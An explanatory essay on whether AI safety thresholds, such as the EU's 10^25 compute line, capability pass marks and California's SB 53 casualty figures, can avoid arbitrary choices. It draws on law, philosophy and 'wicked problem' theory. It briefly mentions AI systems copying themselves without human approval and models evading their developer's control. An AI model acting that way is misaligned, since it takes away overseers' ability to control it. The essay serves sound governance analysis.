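# Whether AI safety thresholds can be set without arbitrary choices

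## What safety thresholds are and what makes a choice arbitrary

In AI law and company policy, a safety threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which a duty, safeguard or prohibition begins to apply. One of the best known is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders. The presumption does not apply to a model trained with slightly fewer operations.

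No known change occurs in a model at exactly 10^25 rather than at 9 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which the White House issued in 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Both numbers are powers of ten, and regulators would presumably have picked different ones if people counted in base eight.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies pledged to specify the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they would work on thresholds too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). If these thresholds have no basis, a company that wants a looser one has as good a case as a regulator that wants a stricter one. Whether they have a basis depends on what a threshold measures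 and on what people mean when they call one arbitrary.

### What a threshold can measure

A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, US aviation regulators hold that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this the most principled kind of threshold because it directly concerns the harm people want to avoid, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

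Companies have mostly used *capability thresholds* instead. These are defined by what a model can do, and usually come with the safeguards required once it can do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used, which is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. A developer doesn't have to abandon a model that reaches a threshold, but must strengthen its protections. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are a proxy for it, because the harm a skill does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared.

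A *compute threshold*, such as the EU's, is set on the number of operations used to train a model. Compute is an even cruder proxy than capability, because it stands in for capability, which itself stands in for risk. But developers can count operations, and can even forecast them before training starts. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Regulators do seem to prefer quantities they can count. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), thresholds based on computing power, revenue or spending are the more common ones in regulation.

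A *red line* marks a capability that no model should have, whatever its safeguards. The term has no settled definition, but Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which surveyed 166 experts. One red line that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in 2024 is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. When a model crosses a red line, the developer should pause its work or withdraw the model if it is already in use, rather than add protections as it would at a capability threshold.

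Capability thresholds and red lines need a *pass mark*, the score on an evaluation at which the conclusion changes. An *evaluation* is a test or study meant to show what a model can do or tends to do. (Educational testers call the pass mark a cut score.) Without a pass mark, a phrase like "significantly help" remains a matter of opinion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that most of Anthropic's capability thresholds have no numbers, and that the company gave its one precise figure, for a speed-up in AI research, without explaining how it would measure the speed-up. Threshold definitions across the field are still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

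### Three complaints in one word

Take a road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A driver might call that limit arbitrary for quite different reasons.

If the council chose 50 only because a contractor had "50" signs left over, the choice is *capricious*, meaning that nobody had a reason for it that bears on what speed limits are for. The limit may still happen to be a good one.

Or perhaps engineers studied the bends, crossings and accident records, and concluded that the limit should be between 45 and 55. The council picked 50. Nobody can say why 50 is better than 51, but the council doesn't need a reason to prefer it. The choice is *underdetermined*, meaning reasons narrow it to a range but not to a single point. It is not capricious, because the same reasons rule out 20 and 90.

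Or the engineers' range may depend on how many minutes of drivers' time are worth one broken leg. Parents who live on the street and commuters give different answers, though neither group is wrong about the facts. The limit then rests on a *contested premise*, a value or assumption that some reasonable people reject.

The US Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928) illustrates the difference between a capricious line and an underdetermined one. Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages with five years or more to run but exempted shorter ones. The majority struck down the distinction as arbitrary because it bore "no reasonable or just relation" to the law's purpose. This was an objection to caprice, and it would apply equally to a line at four or six years. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent addressed underdetermination. He argued that any line between night and day,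 or between childhood and maturity, seems arbitrary when considered alone. But if a line is necessary and logic cannot determine where it should fall, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

Justice Louis Brandeis, also dissenting, listed laws that the Court had already upheld: fire inspections for hotels with 50 rooms but not 49, and a washroom at a mine if 20 workers asked for one but not if 19 did. He also argued that Kentucky had a reason to treat long loans differently, because their holders frequently escaped its general property tax while most short-term lenders paid it. By his account, there was a reason for the distinction, but legislators settled on the five-year cutoff by bargaining. The original bill drew the line at three years, the House moved it to five, the Senate moved it back to three, the House refused, and the Senate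 gave way.

Demanding reasons for a choice, and rejecting it if there are none, is a way to deal with capricious choices, but it doesn't help when a choice is underdetermined. *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, by the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2017), explains why by separating first-order reasons, which favour one option over the others, from second-order reasons, which favour making some choice or other. In his best example, the US interior secretary had a legal duty to decide whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was a threatened species, but scientists had discredited the old method of counting lizards and the new one did not yet give reliable figures. The secretary found that the populations persisted. An appeals court overturned him for lack of evidence, but it could have overturned the opposite finding on the same ground. Vermeule treats this as a sign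 that first-order reasons have run out, at which point a convention, a default or even a coin toss will do.

The lizard case is more extreme than the speed limit, since nobody could narrow the answer at all. Vermeule also thinks officials should first collect whatever information they can get cheaply. He thinks a court was right to intervene when the National Park Service raised the number of cruise ships in Alaska's Glacier Bay without running the low-cost studies that would have dispelled its uncertainty. Officials may also plead uncertainty to cover a choice they made out of favouritism or laziness. They therefore need to support any claim that reasons ran out.

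Neither remedy works when the premise is contested. More accident data will not reconcile the parents with the commuters, and a coin toss would ignore both sides' reasons. It helps to state the premise openly and have someone with the authority to settle it do so, for example through a vote or after a public consultation. A company that responds to a dispute about values with more testing has chosen the wrong remedy, and so has a critic who demands proof that 10^25 is better than 1.1 × 10^25. Anyone who argues, from the theory of "wicked" policy problems or on other grounds, that every safety line is ultimately arbitrary should say which of these complaints they are making.

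### The choices behind one number

Setting a threshold is the last in a series of decisions. Several of the earlier ones are already part of ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation decides what it is protecting, how much risk it will accept and what it will compare that risk with before it assesses any risks. For an AI threshold, the full series is roughly as follows.

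1. Which harm should the threshold prevent?
2. With what state of the world (the *baseline*) should one compare the model's effect?
3. How much of the harm is tolerable, and at what probability?
4. Which capability would bring the harm about?
5. Which test shows that a model has that capability?
6. Which score on the test counts?
7. How certain must the testers be?
8. Who decides?
9. When should they revise the answer?

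Suppose a health ministry fears that AI models will help criminals shut down hospital computers. It counts patients' deaths but not ransom payments. Its baseline is a world in which criminals already have search engines and last year's models. It will tolerate an added chance of one in a thousand per year of an attack that kills ten or more people. Its advisers judge that a model would exceed this limit once it could break into one hospital network in five without skilled help. For a test, the ministry builds 50 simulated networks. A model that can break into a fifth of such networks would average 10 break-ins, but might by luck manage only seven or eight, so the ministry sets the pass mark lower than 10. It wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in five, which means a model counts as safe only if it breaks into five networks or fewer. (At 80% confidence, seven would do.) An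 expert board approves all of this after a public consultation and promises to review it each year.

The published rule would be "no more than five out of fifty", which is only partly a technical matter. The five is not arbitrary in any sense, because it follows by arithmetic from the earlier choices. The choice of 50 networks is underdetermined, since 60 would have worked as well. The 95% is a common convention, but choosing it also means deciding how many safe models the ministry should hold back to catch one dangerous one, and developers and patients may well disagree about that. Leaving out the ransom money is a value judgement, which no number of simulated networks can test. If the advisers had taken "one in five" from a film, that choice would be capricious, and so would everything that depends on it, however careful the statistics.

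Each step down the chain makes the rule easier to apply but takes it further from the original worry. The ministry started from a concern about dying patients and ended up with a rule that counts simulated networks. As one participant says in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it.

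### Why draw sharp lines at all

Instead of setting a threshold, the ministry could ask experts to judge each model individually. Experts can consider who will use the model, what protections surround it and how much good it might do, none of which shows up in a score. Thresholds also let a tiny difference have a large effect. Brandeis cites an Illinois inheritance tax under which someone who inherited $10,000 kept $9,700, while someone who inherited $10,001 kept only $9,600.96, because the extra dollar moved the entire sum into a higher rate. A developer near a threshold has a similar incentive to stop just short of it.

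Still, an outsider can check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a developer has breached its thresholds. Anyone with access to the test can count break-ins, but can't audit an expert's overall impression of a model in the same way.

A threshold known in advance also lets developers plan, and it limits what they can decide later. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to conclude, in hindsight, that their product's risk is acceptable. Setting a limit beforehand makes that harder, although companies may then be tempted to produce low estimates of the risk. A threshold also gives developers with the same result the same duties, regardless of how well they lobby. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a former researcher at a leading AI company calls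 red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant worries that a red line could come too early and handicap useful work, or come too late to be useful.

None of these advantages depends on exactly where in the reasonable range the line falls. A limit of 51 would be as easy to check, as predictable and as even-handed as a limit of 50, so underdetermination is a minor drawback. Caprice and contested premises are more serious problems, because a sharp line can be easy to check and apply to everyone yet target the wrong harm.

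Raman and colleagues accept the trade-off and argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about strict rules, and would let risk thresholds inform decisions without dictating them. The two positions can be combined, because a threshold can trigger an investigation as well as settle a decision. For example, a developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute has to look for dangers in the model, but may still release it.

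## The argument that every safety standard ends in an arbitrary choice

A *safety standard* is a written requirement that a system or its developer must meet to count as safe enough. A threshold is often its central part. One argument is that no such standard can have a firm basis, because of the kind of problem that safety is. This argument goes back to *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley. Americans were then protesting against highways, redevelopment schemes and school programmes designed by professionals. Rittel and Webber thought the professionals had finished the easier work, such as paving streets and laying sewers, and were now applying the same methods to a different kind of problem.

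They called the easier problems *tame*. A chess player who has to force checkmate in five moves knows exactly what the task is and can tell whether a line of play achieves it. They called the other problems *wicked*, meaning tricky or malignant rather than immoral. Their examples include choosing where to put a freeway and adjusting a tax rate, which is closer to setting thresholds. They thought nearly all public policy issues were wicked.

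### What makes a problem wicked

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, of which four bear most directly on standards.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty might be a lack of income, skills or good health, and someone who settles on skills has already partly decided to spend money on schools. Similarly, the health ministry that fears AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could see the problem as AI models that can break into networks, hospitals that run old software, or criminals whom police cannot reach. It would set a threshold for AI models only if it chose the first formulation.

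Planning problems also have no stopping rule. A mathematician can stop once an equation is solved, but a planner could always trace the causes further or look for a better plan. Planners stop for reasons outside the logic of the problem, when they run out of "time, money or patience" and say something like "That's good enough."

Solutions to wicked problems are better or worse, rather than true or false. Qualified chemists can check the proposed structure of a compound against agreed criteria and will normally reach the same conclusion. Many people are entitled to judge a freeway, but none of them can set the criteria for everyone else. A commuter and a family whose house is in its path may both be well informed and still disagree.

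Finally, no test can settle how good a solution was, because its effects continue for years and later harms may outweigh the early benefits. A regulator who sets a strict AI threshold will never see the attacks it prevented, and may not learn for a long time what useful research it delayed.

Rittel and Webber use the word "arbitrary" when they discuss explanations. One can blame street crime on too few police, too many guns or a lack of opportunity, and no procedure identifies the correct explanation. If a city hires more police and crime still rises, supporters of the policy can reply that it would have risen even faster without them. Rittel and Webber conclude that the choice of explanation is "arbitrary in the logical sense". But they add that people choose the explanation they find most plausible, and that an analyst's world view influences the choice most. The choice they describe rests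 on a contested premise and is not capricious.

Rittel and Webber still saw a use for calculation. When analysts build a model to find the best plan, the wicked part is deciding what to measure and which plans to allow. Finding the best plan after that is comparatively routine. The ministry's limit of five break-ins out of 50 came from this kind of routine calculation.

### Where a heap begins

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about AI, but it mentions wicked problems only briefly and focuses on vagueness. It illustrates vagueness with the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. No particular grain seems to make the difference. "Safe" seems to be vague in the same way. One more arithmetic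 operation in training never turns a safe model into a dangerous one, yet some models are safe and others are dangerous.

Dobbe and colleagues describe three ways philosophers explain the missing boundary. *Epistemicists* think there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that people don't know it. Someone who took this view of AI safety would try to find the boundary by collecting more information. Dobbe and colleagues associate this outlook with research on making AI systems learn people's preferences from their behaviour, which assumes that a right answer already exists.

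*Ontic incomparabilists* think the world itself contains no exact boundary between a heap and a non-heap, so even someone who knew everything about the universe would have no grounds for saying that a heap begins at *n* + 1 grains rather than at *n*. Dobbe and colleagues connect this position with value pluralism, the view that human values are too varied to fit into a single scheme, and with critics who reject some systems outright, such as facial recognition, instead of asking for a better version.

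*Semantic indeterminists* think the vagueness is in language. In their view, Persians and Romans could have used different cutoffs for a heap and both been right, because a community settles what a word means by agreeing on how to use it. Dobbe and colleagues see this attitude in the many competing mathematical definitions of fairness and in the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which called for "harmonised standards" but left some technical solutions to the provider's discretion.

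The three views suggest different responses to a threshold such as 10^25 operations. An epistemicist would want research to find the true figure. An ontic incomparabilist would expect research to leave a gap that only a decision can close, and a semantic indeterminist could accept any figure that the relevant community shares. These differences matter less in practice, because even if an exact boundary exists, regulators don't know where it is and still have to draw a line somewhere among the unclear cases. All three views also allow for plenty of clear cases on both sides of a vague boundary, since they agree that one grain is not a heap and a truckload is.

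Dobbe and colleagues think developers also face choices that would be hard even without vagueness. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls two options *on a par* when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose a strict threshold would prevent some attacks but delay a useful medical model by six months, while a looser one would allow the attacks and avoid the delay. An official may be unable to say that either is better. If they were equal, shortening the delay by one day would make the strict threshold clearly better, but it doesn't seem to. When options are on a par, Chang writes, "it may matter very much which you choose", so tossing a coin seems inappropriate.

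Chang had in mind one person or authority weighing the options. Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes a hard choice political. They conclude that no formula can settle what "safe" means for a system. They argue that developers should deliberate with the people the system will affect when deciding what it is for, designing it, testing it and putting it into use. People also need ways to dissent at each stage, so that developers find out when a choice they thought was technical is disputed. If the dissent persists, they say, developers should keep open the option of not building the system.

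This is good advice for finding contested premises, but it does not produce a threshold. Deliberation has no natural end either. A panel discussing the acceptable risk of a hospital attack can always hear one more witness, so it will also stop because of a deadline or a vote. Whether its decision deserves respect depends on who sat on the panel and what reasons they gave.

### Wickedness in AI governance

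Other writers have applied Rittel and Webber's term to AI more directly. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, goes through all ten properties for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people across many domains. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) attributes the wickedness to definitions that vary from one regulatory setting to another. *The wicked problem of AI governance*, a paper from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, emphasises an economic system that steers AI towards profit. These writers agree on the label but formulate the problem differently, which fits Rittel and Webber's view that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation.

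Doker also changes what the missing stopping rule means. Rittel and Webber meant that a planner's work is never complete, whereas Doker means that AGI itself may have no natural end-point, since it could keep improving and set its own goals. If so, regulators should review their thresholds often, but that doesn't make the current ones baseless, just as a council can have good reasons for a speed limit that it may have to revise as cars change.

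*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a similar case without relying on the idea of wickedness. It argues that people's values conflict and change, that no general procedure can certify that a complex model will behave well in every situation, and that models that behave well individually can still cause harm together. Großmann concludes that AI safety is a continuing task that nobody can finish, but accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Reaching a pass mark on a particular test is one such objective, though it does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

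None of these writers sets out the case against standards as a formal argument. Assembled from their work, it would go roughly like this:

1. Deciding how safe an AI system must be is a wicked problem.
2. Wicked problems have no stopping rule.
3. So anyone who writes a safety standard stops working on it for outside reasons, such as a lack of time, money or patience.
4. A choice that depends on such outside reasons is arbitrary.
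5. Therefore, every AI safety standard ends in an arbitrary choice.

(Gene Glass, an education researcher, made a similar argument about exam pass marks in 1978.)

### Is AI safety a wicked problem?

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) argues that some of the big problems in AI are more wicked than others, and that people need to separate questions of fact from questions of value to make progress. Overcoming a technical limitation is not a wicked problem, because researchers have agreed criteria for whether a new method succeeds and can test it. Alignment and governance are better candidates, because people judge solutions to them by their own values. For example, a technology that helps voters control their government counts as progress only for people who prefer democracy.

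A threshold involves both kinds of question. Researchers can test whether a model breaks into one in five simulated networks, and can repeat the test before anyone uses the model, whereas nobody can build a trial freeway and then remove every trace of it. But no test can settle how many deaths the ministry should risk for a useful product. Leech and colleagues think largely factual problems should have near-optimal solutions "given agreement on a loss function", meaning a way of putting different outcomes on one scale. Rittel and Webber would reply that reaching this agreement is the wicked part. The two sides therefore disagree more about how often people will agree on what to calculate than about what calculation can do.

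Others have tried to replace the single label "wicked" with more precise distinctions. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, sorts problems into four groups: tame, value-contested, knowledge-deficient and fully wicked. Adjusting the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most energy is tame. Using AI to monitor wildlife is not, because people disagree about the aims and the monitoring changes how they use and police the land. *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), describes a framework with two dimensions, how complex the system is and how much the people involved differ. Distinctions like these are more useful for setting thresholds than the word "wicked", because research can help with a lack of knowledge but not with a conflict of values.

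Some scholars would drop the concept of wicked problems. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, Arrhenius and Roussos first object that Rittel and Webber compared policy with a caricature of science. Natural scientists also have problems that are hard to define and have no clear test, and climate modellers' technical disagreements can have large political consequences. Social scientists can learn a good deal about which policies work. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty, the problem Rittel and Webber used to illustrate their claim that wicked problems have no definitive formulation.

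Arrhenius and Roussos also object that the ten properties are so vague that all social problems count as wicked on a broad reading and almost none do on a narrow one. The term is still popular. In the Swedish version of their critique, *De lömska lömska problemen* (2025), they report that a Google Scholar search finds it in more than 90,000 articles. Policy scholars have made similar complaints. Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek (2019), in *A critical assessment of the wicked problem concept*, say that the concept's many definitions have caused confusion. *What Is so Wicked About Wicked Problems?* calls it a fad and argues that many supposedly wicked problems fail a strict definition. *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* rejects the concept on philosophical and practical grounds, and argues that the policy sciences already had better ways to describe public problems.

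These criticisms weaken the argument about standards less than one might expect, because it depends on only a couple of the ten properties, chiefly the lack of a stopping rule. An AI threshold can have those properties whether or not "wicked" is a good name for them. The breadth of the concept is a bigger problem. If nearly all public policy issues are wicked, then so are drug safety, building codes and speed limits. An argument that applies equally to all of these gives no special reason to distrust AI standards, and few people would conclude from it that hospitals can do without effective fire doors.

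### Stopping without a stopping rule

Regulators will never be able to tell from the problem of AI safety itself that they have thought enough, but Rittel and Webber's own reasoning suggests that some stopping points are better than others. They say there is no stopping rule partly because the planner "can always do better". If more work can lead to a better plan, then plans differ in quality, and someone who stops too early may end up with a worse one.

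The difference can be large in the ministry's test. Suppose a model can break into one network in five, which is exactly the ministry's limit. If the ministry tested the model on only two networks and approved it if it broke into neither, the model would pass 64% of the time. If the ministry used 50 networks and allowed up to five break-ins, the model would pass only about 5% of the time, so the 50-network rule is clearly better at catching dangerous models.

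Testing on more than 50 networks mainly helps safe models pass. A model that breaks into one network in ten would pass the 50-network test 62% of the time. At the same 95% confidence, it would pass a 60-network test 61% of the time and a 100-network test 88% of the time. So the ministry has a strong reason to prefer 50 networks to two, but hardly any reason to prefer 60 to 50. Whether it should pay for 100 depends on what the networks cost and how much it minds holding back safe models.

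Time and money can also bear on safety. If the ministry spends three more years on its test, hospitals go without the protection for that time, and the ministry has less money for nurses or for replacing old software. A ministry that stops when the delay and expense of another month of study would outweigh the benefit has a reason that directly concerns patients. Vermeule's view that officials should first collect whatever information they can get cheaply rests on a similar comparison. But if officials stop because they are bored or because an election is coming, their reason has nothing to do with safety, and the result may well be capricious.

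Still, deciding whether more study is worthwhile requires people to put some value on deaths, delays and money, so the decision again depends on contested premises. People can also argue for premises that serve their own interests. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) warns that an organisation might argue for a higher number of deaths as the threshold so that its system falls into a lower risk class, with less strict governance.

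Without an ultimate test, nobody can measure all the effects of a standard, but people can still judge whether it was reasonable when regulators adopted it. Großmann notes that in negligence law, courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time, rather than simply by whether it turned out badly. Critics of a threshold can likewise ask what evidence was available and whether the regulator used it.

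### Fixing what reasons leave open

The remaining premise is that a choice is arbitrary if the problem itself does not settle it. Legal philosophers have long had a reply. In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas distinguished two ways of deriving human laws from moral principles. Some laws follow as conclusions, as the rule against killing follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others come from what he called *determinatio*, in which lawmakers specify what the principle leaves general. For example, he thought that reason requires punishment for wrongdoers but does not fix the penalty. He compared this to a builder, who has to give the general idea of a house a particular shape.

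John Finnis, who developed the idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), uses the example of an architect designing a maternity hospital. The building's purpose guides the whole design and rules out many options, but the architect could have made almost any detail somewhat different. Lawmakers setting a legal threshold can be in a position like the architect's. They have a reason to make some definite rule, so that developers can plan, and reasons to keep the number within a certain range. Once they choose a number, people have a reason to follow it exactly, because everyone needs the same one. Drivers in Britain have a similar reason to keep to the left, although keeping to the right would have worked just as well.

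This reply assumes that people share the general principles and that whoever makes the choice has the authority to make it. Aquinas thought people could know the principles through reason, but Rittel and Webber object that members of a diverse society don't share a single idea of the public good. A legislature has a good claim to the authority, while a company deciding how much risk its own product may impose on strangers has a much weaker one.

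Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examine the final step in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). They say that people *choose* when they take one option because they prefer it to the others, and *pick* when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have one than none. A shopper facing a shelf of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one, so the shopper picks, and is rational to do so. The ministry does much the same when it uses 50 networks instead of 51.

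Picking is appropriate only when people are indifferent between the options. The ministry can't pick whether to count ransom payments, because hospitals that have to pay them care about the answer. It also can't pick between two options on a par, because being on a par isn't the same as being indifferent. A shopper who is indifferent between two cans will take the one with a penny off, but a tiny improvement doesn't settle a choice between options on a par.

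People may also stop being indifferent once they know the results. Before the test, nobody minds whether the ministry uses one set of 50 networks or another that is equally difficult. But a developer whose model has just failed on one set by a single break-in will strongly prefer the other. Regulators should therefore pick the set before the test.

### What the argument establishes

A critic has to look at how people made a standard to show that it is capricious. The lack of a stopping rule does not show this. Careful and careless ministries both lack such a rule, so its absence can't be what makes the careless ministry's standard worse.

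The argument does show that most numerical standards are underdetermined. This objection is minor if the range of reasonable numbers is narrow, but serious if the range is very wide, because then whoever picks the number makes most of the decision. The range may well be that wide for AI. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2025 that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

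The argument is strongest when people dispute the premises behind a standard. Rittel and Webber were right that people's values affect how they define a problem and what they count as a good solution, and that calculation alone will not reconcile those values. But such disagreements don't necessarily change every standard. People who disagree about how much a six-month delay matters may still agree that a model needs strong safeguards if it could help an amateur kill thousands. Critics of a threshold therefore need to identify the premise they reject and show how far the threshold would move without it.

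## Choosing the harm to prevent and the baseline to measure it against

Anyone setting a threshold first has to choose which harm it should prevent and what baseline to compare a model's effect with. Legislators in California and New York have made both choices in public, so readers can check what reasons they gave.

The most influential definition of the harm is in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing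 a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Causing such a risk is not itself an offence under SB 53. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so the definition mainly determines which dangers they have to write about. (The words "foreseeable and material" leave open how probable the harm must be.)

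### Where the figures came from

The figures changed several times. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, referred to weapons that cause "mass casualties" without giving a number. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, it also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by autonomous models if they caused at least $500 million in damage. Fortune (2024) reported the same sum when the state Assembly passed the bill that August. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

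SB 53 specified a casualty threshold, which was 100 in July 2025, and doubled the monetary threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that month, explains that a high threshold captures "only the most dire situations". That is a reason not to set the casualty threshold at three, but it supports 50, 100 or 500 about equally well.

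By September the threshold had been halved to 50 victims, which made the bill broader. The committee's second analysis of SB 53 (2025) gives no reason for the change where it explains the definition. It also omits the change from its list of amendments, which it presents as concessions that narrowed the bill. Another analysis from the California Legislature uses 50 alongside terms that the September amendments replaced, which suggests that legislators lowered the number separately and somewhat earlier.

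New York also started at 100. As legislators passed it in June 2025, the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to bring the law closer to California's, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amended act, published by the New York State Legislature as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the figure of 50.

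New York has a good reason to match California's figure of 50, even if 50 is no better than 100, because developers can then work with one definition. That doesn't explain why California chose 50. It may have done so because a lower figure is less burdensome in a law that mostly requires disclosure. If a mistaken judgement could block a release, as under New York's original Act, legislators might want to reserve the rule for larger disasters. That would be a sensible reason, but the committee's explanation of the definition doesn't mention it. The figure is underdetermined, and without a recorded reason outsiders can't easily tell whether it is also capricious.

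Companies have used much higher figures. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* objects that such numbers lack a rigorous justification and that whoever sets them gains some power to define the value of human life. Pairing a number of victims with a dollar amount implies a kind of exchange rate. California's law treats about 50 victims as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million each. The July 2025 version of the bill implied $10 million each, and Anthropic's figures suggest something nearer $100 million. Legislators probably didn't intend to double the value of a victim when they halved the number of victims, but anyone who defends the definition also has to defend that ratio.

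### What the definition leaves out

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The law also leaves out some very large losses. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each. The victims lose $2 billion, but no single fraud comes close to the $1 billion threshold. The July version of the bill might have included a campaign like this because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted law covers only a single incident.

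Legislators also narrowed the ways of causing harm that the bill covers. In July it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final wording requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack that human criminals direct. For the health ministry in the earlier example, this means that California's definition would mostly exclude criminals' attacks on hospitals, regardless of how many patients die.

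Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model", and *Measurement challenges* identifies further gaps in this definition. Several models might together enable a disaster that none could enable alone. A model might also contribute indirectly, for example by setting off an arms race that makes war more likely. California's "materially contribute" is broader than "directly caused", but a developer would still have to link an arms race to a single incident.

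Defining harm narrowly has practical advantages. It is easier to count the victims of one explosion than to work out how much a model contributed to a general rise in fraud, and a developer can't file an incident report for harm that has no specific date. But fraud ruins a family just as badly when the other victims lose their money on different days. Whether the law should cover such losses depends on which harms deserve special rules, and people disagree about that.

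### One model, several baselines

Once the ministry knows which harm it wants to prevent, it needs a baseline. The risk that a model adds to the baseline is its *marginal risk*. Suppose analysts estimate that, without AI models, the chance of a hospital attack that kills at least ten people would be 2 in 1,000 per year. Last year's models raised it to 2.6 in 1,000. A developer wants to release a new model that would raise it to 3.4 in 1,000. The ministry has said it will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 1,000.

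| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 2.0 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 | Fails |
| Last year's models | 2.6 in 1,000 | 0.8 in 1,000 | Passes |
| Last year's models and a rival's new one | 3.3 in 1,000 | 0.1 in 1,000 | Passes easily |

The model and the limit are the same in each row, so the choice of baseline alone decides whether the developer may go ahead.

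A world without AI models has the advantage of being a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates this baseline from historical frequencies, case studies, incident reports and expert views, then estimates how much language models change each step of an attack. The method works somewhat differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no earlier rate to start from. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues would usually use marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one.

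A fourth option is to compare the model with a person doing the same job. This compares skill per attempt but misses differences in the number of attempts. If skilled human testers break into 15 of the ministry's 50 simulated networks and the model breaks into 10, the model may look acceptable because it is worse than the experts. However, there are few such experts, most of them don't want to attack hospitals, and each can work on only a limited number of networks at once, while criminals could run thousands of copies of the model.

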